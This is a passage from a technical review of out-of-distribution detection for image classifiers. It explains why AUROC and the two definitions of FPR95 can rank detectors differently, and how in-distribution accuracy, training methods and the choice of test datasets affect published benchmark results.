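A simple model shows how the disagreement arises. In this model, a higher score means an input is more likely to be OOD, the reverse of the convention used so far. ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so σ is the ratio of the OOD spread to the ID spread. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ(1.645) is 95%.

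AUROC is the chance that a random OOD score is higher than a random ID score. The difference between the two scores is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1 + σ², which gives:

AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

To flag 95% of OOD inputs, the threshold must be 1.645 OOD standard deviations below the OOD mean, at μ − 1.645σ. The share of ID inputs above this threshold is:

False rejection at 95% recall = Φ(1.645σ − μ)

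To accept 95% of ID inputs, the threshold must be at 1.645. The share of OOD inputs below it is:

Missed detection at 95% acceptance = Φ((1.645 − μ) / σ)

The table applies these formulas to two detectors.

| Detector | μ | σ | AUROC | False rejection | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.921 | 36% | 36% |
| B | 3.5 | 2 | 0.941 | 42% | 18% |

B does better on AUROC and missed detection but worse on false rejection. Its average OOD score is much further from the ID scores than A's, but its OOD scores are also twice as spread out, so some of them lie among the ID scores. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, B needs a threshold of 0.21 and A needs one of 0.355, so B rejects more ID inputs. For missed detection, both detectors use a threshold of 1.645, and most of B's OOD scores are well above it.

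The winner also changes with the required recall:

| Recall | False rejection, A | False rejection, B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 23.6% | 17.4% |
| 95% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| 99% | 62.8% | 87.5% |

The ROC curves cross at a recall of 93.3%, where both detectors reject 30.9% of ID inputs. If the convention were 90% recall, B would score better on all three measures.

In this model, each detector's ROC curve becomes a straight line with slope 1/σ when both axes are converted to normal quantiles (the quantile of a rate r is the z for which Φ(z) = r). The curves of two detectors with different values of σ therefore cross exactly once, although the crossing may be at a threshold that nobody would use. Detectors with the same σ have parallel lines, so all three measures agree on which is better.

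μ determines which measures disagree. With σ = 2, B matches A on missed detection at μ = 2.36, on AUROC at μ = 3.16 and on false rejection at μ = 3.64. If B's μ were 3, B would have a lower AUROC than A, at 0.910, but still a much lower missed detection rate, at 25%.

### Reversals in the GEN experiments

In Liu and colleagues' tests of GEN, FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images that the detector misses. Their 54 values for post-hoc scores on ImageNet-O confirm this, because all are multiples of 0.05%, the smallest possible step with 2,000 OOD images.

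The table gives some of their results in percent. The BiT figures are averages over the four original OOD datasets.

| Classifier and OOD data | Score | AUROC | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, four datasets | GEN | 80.00 | 81.00 |
| BiT, four datasets | MSP | 76.97 | 78.69 |
| BiT, four datasets | GradNorm | 73.42 | 71.33 |
| Swin, ImageNet-O | GEN | 84.45 | 54.00 |
| Swin, ImageNet-O | Energy | 82.00 | 45.85 |

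On BiT, GEN has a higher AUROC than MSP but also misses more OOD images. This happens on each of the four datasets, so averaging does not explain it. If GEN gives some familiar images unusually low scores, the threshold has to drop to accept them, and the detector then misses more images from every OOD dataset.

Among the scores that need no training data, GradNorm has the lowest average AUROC on BiT but also the lowest average missed detection rate. Its results vary widely between datasets. On Textures, GradNorm is the best on both measures. On OpenImage-O, its AUROC is 13 points below GEN's, and its missed detection rate is only 1 point lower.

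GradNorm misses few OOD images on BiT, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be due to the classifier's lower accuracy or to other properties of the model. Lower accuracy is an unlikely explanation, because GradNorm misses about 95% of OOD images on both RepVGG and ResNet-50-D, which are slightly less accurate than BiT. BiT's unusually informative feature sizes are a more plausible cause.

On Swin with ImageNet-O, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images catches 54% of OOD images with energy and 46% with GEN. GEN still has the higher AUROC, so it must catch more OOD images at some thresholds that reject more ID images. Solving the bell-shaped model's equations for the published AUROC and missed detection rates gives an OOD spread of 1.1 times the ID spread for GEN and 1.7 times for energy. As a rough estimate, the two ROC curves would then cross at a false rejection rate of about 17%.

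The same calculation puts false rejection at 95% recall at about 63% for GEN and 84% for energy. If the real scores behave like this, GEN would do clearly better than energy under the other definition of FPR95. These figures are only estimates, because determining μ and σ uses both published numbers, leaving none to check whether the scores are bell-shaped.

For BiT on OpenImage-O, the calculated spread of ID scores is 1.7 times that of OOD scores for GEN and 1.5 times for MSP. Detector B has the opposite pattern. A wide ID spread raises missed detection, and a wide OOD spread raises false rejection.

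Such reversals are fairly common in these experiments, which compare seven scores (MSP, maximum logit, energy, GradNorm, ODIN, Shannon entropy and GEN) on six classifiers and four OOD datasets. In seven of the 24 tests, the score with the best AUROC differs from the one with the lowest missed detection. Five of these seven tests are on ImageNet-O, and in four of those five, GEN has the best AUROC and energy has the lowest missed detection. With ResNet-50-D on ImageNet-O, for example, GEN's AUROC is 64.24% and energy's is 53.99%, barely better than guessing, yet GEN misses 92.50% of the images and energy misses 89.95%.

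ImageNet-O is the hardest of the four datasets, so the measures can disagree most on it. Averaged over all 24 tests, GEN is the best of the seven scores on both measures.

Some differences between the AUROC and false rejection rankings are too small to matter. On ViT with iNaturalist, energy's AUROC is 0.03 points higher than GEN's, but GEN misses 21 fewer images out of 10,000. On Swin with ImageNet-O, however, energy misses 163 fewer images than GEN out of 2,000, far more than sampling error would explain.

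### How averaging can change the winner

Krumpl and colleagues report AUROC and FPR95 for 56 versions of ResNet-50, averaged over 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets, so their results rank trained networks rather than detectors. Their FPR95 is probably false rejection at 95% recall, because they use the OpenOOD software, which treats OOD as the positive class in version 1.5.

The table shows the best network by each measure within four groups of training methods. Each entry gives AUROC followed by FPR95, in percent.

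| Training method | Best by AUROC | Best by FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Zero-perturbation version (88.90, 42.27) | Same network |
| Data augmentation | AugMix (89.72, 40.78) | AutoAugment (89.54, 40.22) |
| Contrastive or self-supervised learning | SimCLRv2 (87.99, 41.76) | DINO (87.46, 40.19) |
| Improved training recipes | timm A2 (86.74, 55.11) | timm C2 (83.42, 47.52) |

Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network. Data augmentation uses modified copies of the training images. Contrastive and self-supervised methods first learn features by comparing images. The timm recipes combine several techniques to raise accuracy.

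In three of the four groups, the network with the highest AUROC does not have the lowest FPR95. The differences are small for data augmentation, but among the improved recipes A2 leads by 3.3 points on AUROC but trails by 7.6 points on FPR95. DINO has the lowest FPR95 of all 56 networks, although more than 20 others have a higher AUROC.

Average AUROC and average false rejection can rank two detectors differently even if their ROC curves don't cross in any individual test. The table shows this for two invented detectors, X and Y, using the bell-shaped model with σ = 1. Each entry gives AUROC followed by false rejection at 95% recall.

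| Detector | Easy dataset | Hard dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 85.6%, 55.8% | 85.6%, 55.8% | 85.6%, 55.8% |
| Y | 99.3%, 3.2% | 63.8%, 87.4% | 81.6%, 45.3% |

Y beats X on both measures on the easy dataset but does worse on both on the hard one. On average, X has the better AUROC and Y the better false rejection rate. AUROC cannot rise above 100%, so Y leads X by only 14 points on the easy dataset, while it trails by 22 on the hard one. Y's false rejection rate is 53 points lower than X's on the easy dataset and 32 points higher on the hard one. A detector with very uneven results can therefore rank better on average false rejection than on average AUROC.

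The results of Krumpl and colleagues fit this pattern. DINO's FPR95 varies more across detectors and datasets than AugMix's (standard deviations of 32 and 27 points), and C2's varies more than A2's (30 and 23 points). Two other networks have the same average AUROC, 84.65%. The one trained on stylised ImageNet photographs has an average FPR95 of 47.16% with a standard deviation of 34 points, while timm A1 has an average of 57.85% with a standard deviation of 19 points. Crossing curves may also contribute, but the averages are not enough to separate the two causes.

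An unclear definition of FPR95 makes such differences hard to interpret. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 post-hoc methods on medical images, with AUROC as the primary measure. It treats OOD as the positive class but describes FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, this would be 5% for every detector, because the false positives are the remaining ID data, so FPR95 there presumably refers to one of the two usual rates.

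*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) makes a similar comparison for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act through trial and error. It tests eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander, including noisy sensors and a stuck engine control. Its FPR95 is the share of normal readings that set off an alarm when the detector catches 95% of abnormal ones. The detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest FPR95 on eight of the nine faults.

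The exception was a fault that changed the lander's motion only when its main engine fired. A detector that predicts the lander's next state had an AUROC of 0.636 and a false alarm rate of 87.6%. Another, based on statistics of recent readings, had a lower AUROC, 0.489, but also a lower false alarm rate, 76.4%. Both detectors would be nearly useless against this fault, so the difference in ranking has little practical importance. Mittag and colleagues report both measures because a detector in use has a single threshold, so its false alarm rate at that threshold matters.

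### Partial AUROC and other recall levels

If a partial AUROC limits false rejection to 10%, detector A from the two-detector example has an average recall of 59% and B has 80%. Each percentage is the chance that a random OOD input looks more suspicious than a random ID input from the most suspicious 10% of ID inputs. Guessing would give 5%, so the usual AUROC baseline of 50% does not apply.

Unlike the full AUROC, a partial AUROC depends on which class is positive. Restricting the false positive rate to at most 10% limits false rejection if OOD is positive, but limits missed detection if ID is positive. The second limit keeps only the part of the curve where OOD recall is at least 90%. The table shows the average true positive rate within each limit.

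| Positive class | Limit | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | False rejection at most 10% | 59% | 80% |
| ID | Missed detection at most 10% | 59% | 52% |

B scores higher under the first limit and A scores higher under the second, so a paper that reports a partial AUROC has to state both the positive class and the limit.

Limiting false rejection to 10% also means the estimate relies on less data, because only the most suspicious tenth of the ID inputs affects it. That tenth would be 5,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, but about 29 recordings in a test with 288 ID recordings.

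Researchers can also report error rates at several recall levels. Rates at 90%, 95% and 99% recall would show that A and B swap places, and a developer who needs 90% recall could look up the rate at that level. However, rates at very high recall depend on few OOD inputs. At 99% recall on ImageNet-O, only 20 images determine the threshold. Reporting three recall levels would also triple the number of error rates in a table, and developers could make their method look better than it is by highlighting only the level at which it wins.

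*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) fixes the false alarm rate instead, and reports AUROC and the share of OOD inputs detected at that rate. At a 5% false alarm rate, this share is 100% minus missed detection at 95% acceptance, which gives 64% for A and 82% for B. Developers who know how many false alarms they can tolerate can use this figure directly, but they can't tell from it how many false alarms they would get at 95% recall.

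Publishing the individual scores would let readers calculate the error rates at any threshold. For Swin on ImageNet-O, this would take 52,000 numbers per detector, which would fit in a small file.

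## In-distribution accuracy and its relation to detection

ID accuracy, the share of ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly, measures how well the classifier does its main task. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the confidence scores, so they would not show that a classifier had become worse at this task. For example, a food classifier that flagged every selfie would have an excellent AUROC, but it would be of little use if it confused soup with stew.

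Researchers report accuracy next to detection results because methods that improve detection can make a classifier much less accurate. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, UDG, a method that trains on extra unlabelled images, had an accuracy of 68.11% on the 200-class version of ImageNet, compared with 86.37% for ordinary training.

### Detectors that alter the features

Post-hoc scores such as MSP leave ID accuracy unchanged. Some post-hoc methods keep the network's weights but alter the features before the last layer computes the logits, so the largest logit can belong to a different class.

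Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced one such method, ASH. For a ResNet-50, it usually works on the 2,048 features that enter the last layer:

1. Find the value that a chosen percentage of the image's features fall below, and set those features to zero.
2. Adjust the remaining features. ASH-P leaves them as they are, ASH-B gives them all the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them all by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the features before and after step 1.
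3. Compute the logits from the result and use negative energy as the confidence score.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when the altered features also determine the predicted class. AUROC is a percentage, averaged over iNaturalist, Textures and two scene datasets.

| Method | Features set to zero | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, unaltered features | None | 86.17 | 76.13 |
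| ReAct | None (clips large values) | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| ASH-B | 65% | 95.06 | 74.12 |
| ASH-S | 90% | 95.12 | 74.98 |

ASH-S raises AUROC by 9 points and lowers accuracy by 1.15 points, a net loss of 575 correct labels among the 50,000 test images. Its accuracy falls from 76.01% with 65% of the features removed to 64.98% with 99% removed. ASH-B erases the differences between the features it keeps, so its accuracy instead improves as it removes more features, and is highest with 80% to 90% removed.

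Djurisic and colleagues also replaced the values of the remaining features with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of the features removed, accuracy was still 72.16% and AUROC 90.80%. Most of the information about the class evidently comes from which features are large, and comparatively little from their exact values.

ASH-P and ASH-S have the same accuracy when they remove the same share of features. ASH-S also multiplies an image's remaining features by a positive number, but this scales all the logits equally, apart from the learned offsets, so the largest logit stays the largest. The larger logits make the softmax probabilities more extreme, as a lower temperature would, so Djurisic and colleagues are wrong to write that the softmax output is unchanged. The multiplier also differs between images, so it can change how they rank by detection score without changing their predicted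 classes.

A developer can avoid the loss of accuracy by taking the predicted class from the original features and only the confidence score from the altered ones. Zhang and colleagues list ASH with an accuracy of 76.18%, the same as every other post-hoc method on the same network. When ASH works on the last features, the extra calculation is just one more pass through the final linear layer, a tiny part of the network's computation, though Djurisic and colleagues call this approach cumbersome and prefer a single calculation for both tasks. Their objection is stronger if ASH acts earlier, because the system then has to repeat all the later layers. But with a single calculation, adding the multiplier of ASH-S in the third of ResNet-50's four blocks cut accuracy from 75% to 5%.

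### What training methods gained and lost

Training-based methods can change accuracy no matter how the system obtains its labels. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. The first two rows use the same ordinary classifiers.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 88.03 | 95.06 |
| Ordinary training, nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 | 95.06 |
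| Outlier exposure | 94.82 | 94.63 |
| RotPred | 92.68 | 95.35 |
| UDG | 89.91 | 92.36 |
| CSI | 89.51 | 91.16 |

Outlier exposure raised AUROC by 6.8 points over MSP and lowered accuracy by 0.43 points, or about 39 of the 9,000 test images. The drop in accuracy is probably real, because accuracy also fell by 0.41 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.55 points on the 200-class ImageNet. The 0.43-point drop alone could be due to chance, since each figure is an average of three training runs and accuracy varied between runs by a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

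Outlier exposure improves detection because test images that resemble the OOD training images also get low confidence. Zhang and colleagues took the OOD training images from 597 ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test data but resemble the Tiny ImageNet classes that do. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had the best near-OOD AUROC, 88.30%, but its far-OOD AUROC was only 81.41%, below the 82.40% that nearest-neighbour distance achieved on an ordinary classifier.

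The small loss of accuracy probably comes from features that familiar and unfamiliar objects share. If the OOD training images include vehicles that look like trucks, the network learns to rely less on the shared features and may misclassify a few borderline trucks. The loss can be larger than the drop in ID accuracy. Li and colleagues found much larger losses from outlier exposure on familiar classes with a changed appearance, which the usual ID test set does not contain.

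Classifiers trained with CSI made 79% more mistakes than ordinary ones, and nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary classifier still had a higher AUROC. CSI is a form of contrastive learning. The network learns to give similar features to different crops of the same photograph, and different features to other photographs and to rotated copies. This encourages it to learn more about how familiar objects normally look than it needs to tell ten classes apart. The extra task may compete with classification, or the network may need more training to do both well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that complicated training methods need larger networks or longer training on large datasets. On CIFAR-100, CSI's accuracy was 61.60%, compared with 77.25% for ordinary training.

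RotPred, which also trains the network to predict the angle by which an image is rotated, improved detection on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it had worse detection and accuracy than ordinary training with MSP.

Data augmentation can improve both measures on ImageNet, even though it is meant to improve classification. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each training photograph and trains the network to give them similar predictions. The table compares AugMix with ordinary training and two other augmentation methods. PixMix blends training photographs with abstract patterns such as fractals, and StyleAugment redraws them in the style of paintings. Each AUROC entry gives the near-OOD value, then the far-OOD value, in percent.

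| Training | ID accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.18 | 76.02, 85.23 | 78.17, 95.74 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 77.49, 86.67 | 82.16, 96.05 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86, 85.63 | 78.92, 92.17 |
| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 75.78, 85.73 | 78.21, 94.90 |

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on spurious features, which are patterns that happen to accompany a class in the training photographs but aren't part of the object. An unfamiliar image may contain the same patterns and so get a high score. Varied training images make these patterns less reliable, so the network depends more on the object itself, which helps it name familiar objects and reject unfamiliar ones. This explanation accounts for AugMix but not for PixMix with ASH, where accuracy rose by 1.3 points and far-OOD AUROC fell by 3.6.

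A method from 2026 also improved both measures in most tests. RefCal, by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, trains the network in two stages. In the first, the encoder learns to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. The goal is to make the following difference small for each image:

½ × (distance to the nearest image of the same class)² − ½ × (distance to the nearest image of another class)²

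The encoder minimises a standard contrastive loss rather than these differences directly. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues show that this loss is always larger than the sum of the differences over all images. The second stage keeps the encoder fixed and trains a linear layer to predict the classes. An additional loss in this stage can encourage well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the classifier is right.

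On CIFAR-100, RefCal raised accuracy from 73.89% to 76.11%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, it raised AUROC from 95.9% to 97.5%. Both gains plausibly come from well-separated classes, which keep familiar images far from the class boundaries and leave the space between clusters for unfamiliar images. But accuracy and AUROC do not always improve together. When Hebbalaguppe and colleagues combined RefCal with MMCE, a calibration loss, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 72.68% to 75.04%, while AUROC on CIFAR-10 against house numbers fell from 98.3% to 97.3%.

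### How accuracy enters AUROC

Part of the link between accuracy and detection is arithmetic. Suppose a test set has n ID inputs and m OOD inputs, and the classifier correctly labels a fraction a of the ID inputs. Let A₁ be the AUROC for separating the correctly classified ID inputs from the OOD inputs, and A₂ the AUROC for separating the misclassified ID inputs from the OOD inputs.

The correctly classified inputs form an × m pairs with the OOD inputs, and the detector ranks a share A₁ of these pairs correctly. The misclassified inputs form (1 − a)n × m pairs, of which it ranks a share A₂ correctly. Adding the two and dividing by all n × m pairs gives:

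AUROC = a × A₁ + (1 − a) × A₂

If A₁ is 0.90 and A₂ is 0.68, a classifier with 76% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.847, and one with 81% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.858. The five-point increase in accuracy adds 1.1 points of AUROC, which is the change in accuracy multiplied by the gap between A₁ and A₂.

This gain depends on A₁ and A₂ staying the same, but they can change. Suppose the extra 5% of images become correct but keep their old scores. Their low scores now count toward the correctly classified group, so A₁ falls to 0.886 and the overall AUROC stays at 0.847. Higher accuracy raises the AUROC only if the classifier also becomes more confident about the images it now gets right, or if other scores improve.

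False rejection at 95% recall splits in the same way because its threshold depends only on the OOD inputs, whereas missed detection at 95% acceptance doesn't because its threshold is set by the ID inputs, mostly the lowest-scoring 5%. An ImageNet classifier with 76% accuracy misclassifies 24% of ID images. If the score is low mainly when the classifier's prediction is uncertain, many of the lowest-scoring ID images will be misclassified ones, which can lower the threshold for every OOD dataset.

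The gap between A₁ and A₂ varies greatly between detectors. Krumpl and colleagues measured it for MSP, GRAM and KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. The table gives their AUROCs in percent, averaged over 56 networks. The last column shows how well each score separates correct from incorrect predictions on ID images.

| Detector | Correctly classified against OOD | Misclassified against OOD | Correct against misclassified |
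|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

MSP is the best of the three on correctly classified images and by far the worst on misclassified ones. At 76.19% accuracy, the formula gives an overall AUROC of 85.2% for MSP, 87.9% for KNN (Krumpl and colleagues report an average of 87.93%) and 89.7% for GRAM. If each method's AUROC on correctly classified and misclassified images stayed the same, MSP would overtake KNN at an accuracy of about 91% and GRAM at about 95%. Comparisons on CIFAR-10, where classifiers are usually more than 90% accurate, therefore hide a weakness of MSP that matters on ImageNet.

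GRAM's scores are almost unrelated to whether a prediction is correct, so higher classifier accuracy alone barely improves its detection results. This makes GRAM dependable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs but of little use for catching the classifier's mistakes on in-distribution ones.

The formula also shows that higher accuracy explains little of AugMix's gain in AUROC. With MSP's gap of 23 points, an extra 1.45 points of accuracy would add about 0.3 points of AUROC. MSP's AUROC rose by about 1.5 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, so most of the improvement must have come from better scores within the two groups.

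### Do better classifiers detect better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, argued that classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy also detect OOD data better. They trained a small network on some classes of a dataset and used the remaining classes as OOD data, for example six classes of CIFAR-10 against the other four. Across three methods and several datasets, accuracy and AUROC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line.

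That figure is weaker evidence than it would be if all the results came from one dataset. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from other digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. These differences could produce a high correlation even if a more accurate classifier on any one dataset were no better at detection.

Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet test avoids this problem by comparing different networks on the same data. They chose 1,000 OOD classes that are similar in meaning to the ImageNet classes and 1,000 that are less similar. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for the more similar classes and 0.63 for the less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. They also improved the training of a single network on Tiny ImageNet, with changes that included longer training and more augmentation, and its AUROC rose along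 with its accuracy. This is better evidence that improving a classifier can improve detection, although the new training may have improved accuracy and detection separately.

Calibration may explain why classifiers with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tend to be better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, so a network that minimised it on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. If a more accurate network is closer to this ideal, its confidence should be a better guide to when it is wrong, and it is always wrong on an OOD input. However, calibration on ID data does not constrain the network's confidence on OOD inputs. The argument also assumes that accuracy and calibration improve together.

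Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers with MSP. They took the OOD images from classes in the larger ImageNet-21k collection that did not overlap with the ID classes. The classifiers' rankings by accuracy and by AUROC had a Spearman correlation of 0.65.

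Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and OOD detection was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on how difficult the OOD classes were. Some of this drop is expected, since correlations shrink when the networks being compared have similar accuracies. But the AUROC for separating a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes was more strongly correlated with OOD detection in this group, at 0.54 to 0.77, than among all classifiers, at 0.4 to 0.5. This AUROC is therefore a better guide than accuracy for choosing between highly accurate networks for use with MSP.

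Both studies compare networks that differ in architecture, size and training data, any of which could improve accuracy and detection separately. Training data are a particular concern because some of the networks were first trained on ImageNet-21k, which includes many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Vaze and colleagues point this out for the ViT they tested.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, reached the opposite conclusion for large datasets. Krumpl and colleagues report that it found a negative correlation between accuracy and the detection of new classes, but they object that it covered a narrow set of models and concentrated on outlier exposure, so it would have missed any positive relationship among less accurate networks.

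### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet, so that the networks would differ in training method but not in size, architecture or data. Of the eight OOD datasets, two are near-OOD, three are far-OOD, two contain small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes, and one consists of synthetic images that simulate problems such as sensor failures.

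Among networks no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), accuracy and AUROC had a Spearman correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks the correlation was −0.08, and across all the networks it was 0.04. Average detection thus improved with accuracy at first and then declined slightly. The same pattern appeared in all four groups of OOD data, and in FPR95 as well as AUROC.

The decline is much less certain than the rise. Krumpl and colleagues report p-values far below 0.001 for all three correlations. A correlation across 56 independent networks would have a standard error of about 0.13, so p-values this small are possible only if the analysis counts each network many times, once for each detector and group of OOD data. Those results are not independent. The study is good evidence that accuracy beyond the baseline does not reliably improve detection, but weak evidence that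 it generally makes detection worse.

The rise in detection with accuracy may not mean that accuracy itself improves detection, because most of the less accurate networks had adversarial training. Stronger alterations to the training images lower accuracy and also reduce the differences between logits, which the detectors rely on. In one series, raising the strength of the alterations from 0 to 5 cut accuracy from 75.90% to 56.15% and average AUROC from 88.90% to 74.45%.

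Individual networks show that ID accuracy can be a poor predictor of OOD detection. The table gives each network's ID accuracy, AUROC averaged over detectors and datasets, and calibration error (the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy), all in percent.

| Training | ID accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised photographs only | 60.22 | 84.65 | 6.80 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 | 1.88 |
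| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 | 20.40 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 18.79 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 | 8.71 |

The network trained on stylised photographs and the one trained with timm A1 have the same average AUROC, although their accuracies differ by 20 points. The AugMix and MixUp networks have almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 5.6 points.

MixUp trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Both make the network less likely to memorise its training images. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so the scores of ID and OOD images overlap more.

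These results also undermine the calibration argument of Vaze and colleagues. The original network has a calibration error of 3.62%. MixUp raised accuracy by more than a percentage point but made calibration far worse, and detection was poor. Calibration might predict detection in cases where accuracy does not, but it is not reliable either. For example, a network trained with SwAV, a self-supervised method, has a calibration error of 2.49% and an average AUROC of 84.07%.

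The relationship with accuracy also depends on the detector. Up to the baseline, KNN and fDBD improved much less steeply than MSP and GEN. Beyond the baseline, both GRAM and GEN declined negligibly. KLM, which compares an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for its predicted class, did not decline. MSP's steep rise fits its large gap between correctly classified and misclassified images. GEN uses the same probabilities, so it probably has a similar weakness.

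However, that gap cannot explain the whole pattern. When Krumpl and colleagues used only correctly classified ID images, average AUROC still rose and then fell as accuracy increased. The same happened when they used only misclassified images, though average AUROC was about 10 points lower. How a network is trained therefore affects how well its scores separate ID from OOD images, separately from its effect on the number of mistakes.

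### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. The group of OOD data accounted for 34.22%. The interaction between network and detector, which is the variation left after accounting for the average performance of each, came next at 21.05%. Its share rose to 33.4% when they excluded the near-OOD data, on which all detectors perform poorly.

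In an example from Zhang and colleagues, whether a new training method improved detection depended on the detector. On the 200-class ImageNet, RegMixup, a variant of MixUp, raised accuracy from 86.37% to 87.25%. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 83.34% to 84.13% with the MSP detector but fell from 82.38% to 79.38% with ASH.

Many detectors work best on the kind of network their designers used. ASH, SCALE and ReAct all had their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50, probably because they rely on the typical size of its features, which newer training methods change. GRAM lost only 1.74 points on average when the training changed, and fDBD lost 2.17. For networks with unusual or heavily regularised training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, or a separate test on that network.

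Zhang and colleagues' main results apply only to ResNet-50, although those of a smaller experiment with ViTs were similar. The researchers had expected transformers to detect OOD images better because of their higher accuracy. The ViT and Swin classifiers they tested had accuracies of 81.14% and 81.59%, compared with 76.18% for ResNet-50, but were not clearly better at detection. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while a modified version of Mahalanobis distance did much better.

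## How the choice of test data changes the numbers

An AUROC or FPR95 measures a detector on one pair of ID and OOD datasets, and another OOD dataset can give a very different result. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a large ImageNet classifier. Even with the best detector for each dataset, the share of OOD images missed when 95% of ID images were accepted ranged from 1.2% on photographs of plants to 65.0% on unfamiliar objects they found in ImageNet's validation set.

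### The OpenOOD v1.5 datasets

Zhang and colleagues fixed a set of OOD datasets for each ID dataset so that papers would report comparable numbers.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Same four | Same |
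| ImageNet, 200 or 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 other images from OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K. Every near-OOD group includes one dataset from the same source as the ID data, so a detector cannot do well on that dataset just by responding to a different style of photograph.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet groups by how well detectors did on them, so low near-OOD results on ImageNet partly reflect that sorting and are not evidence that similar-looking images are harder to detect. The CLIP distances of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this circularity because they do not depend on any detector's results.

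OpenOOD's groups have also changed. In the 2022 version, Yang and colleagues used textures, digits and house numbers as the far-OOD sets for ImageNet and listed iNaturalist and OpenImage-O separately. Those two datasets are now far-OOD as well, so group averages from the two versions are not comparable.

### Reversals that averages hide

The table gives AUROC in percent for the 1,000-class ImageNet. LogitNorm is a training method that rescales every image's logits to the same overall size, to reduce overconfidence. The last column weights the five OOD datasets equally.

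| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 81.55 |
| LogitNorm | 74.62 | 91.54 | 84.77 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | 84.44 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.10 | 90.18 | 82.55 |

All three alternatives beat MSP on far-OOD data and on average, but do worse than MSP on near-OOD data. A developer who expected unfamiliar objects to resemble the known ones would choose the wrong method if they relied on the last column.

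The average also depends on how the datasets are weighted. Nearest-neighbour distance leads MSP by 1.0 point when the five datasets count equally, but by only 0.02 points when the two groups count equally. Lee and Kang (2026) found in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that this choice changed some CIFAR-100 results by more than a point.

The ranking of methods also changes with the in-distribution data. ASH has the best near-OOD AUROC of the post-hoc methods on the full ImageNet, at 78.17%, but on CIFAR-10 it reaches only 75.27%, nearly 13 points below MSP.

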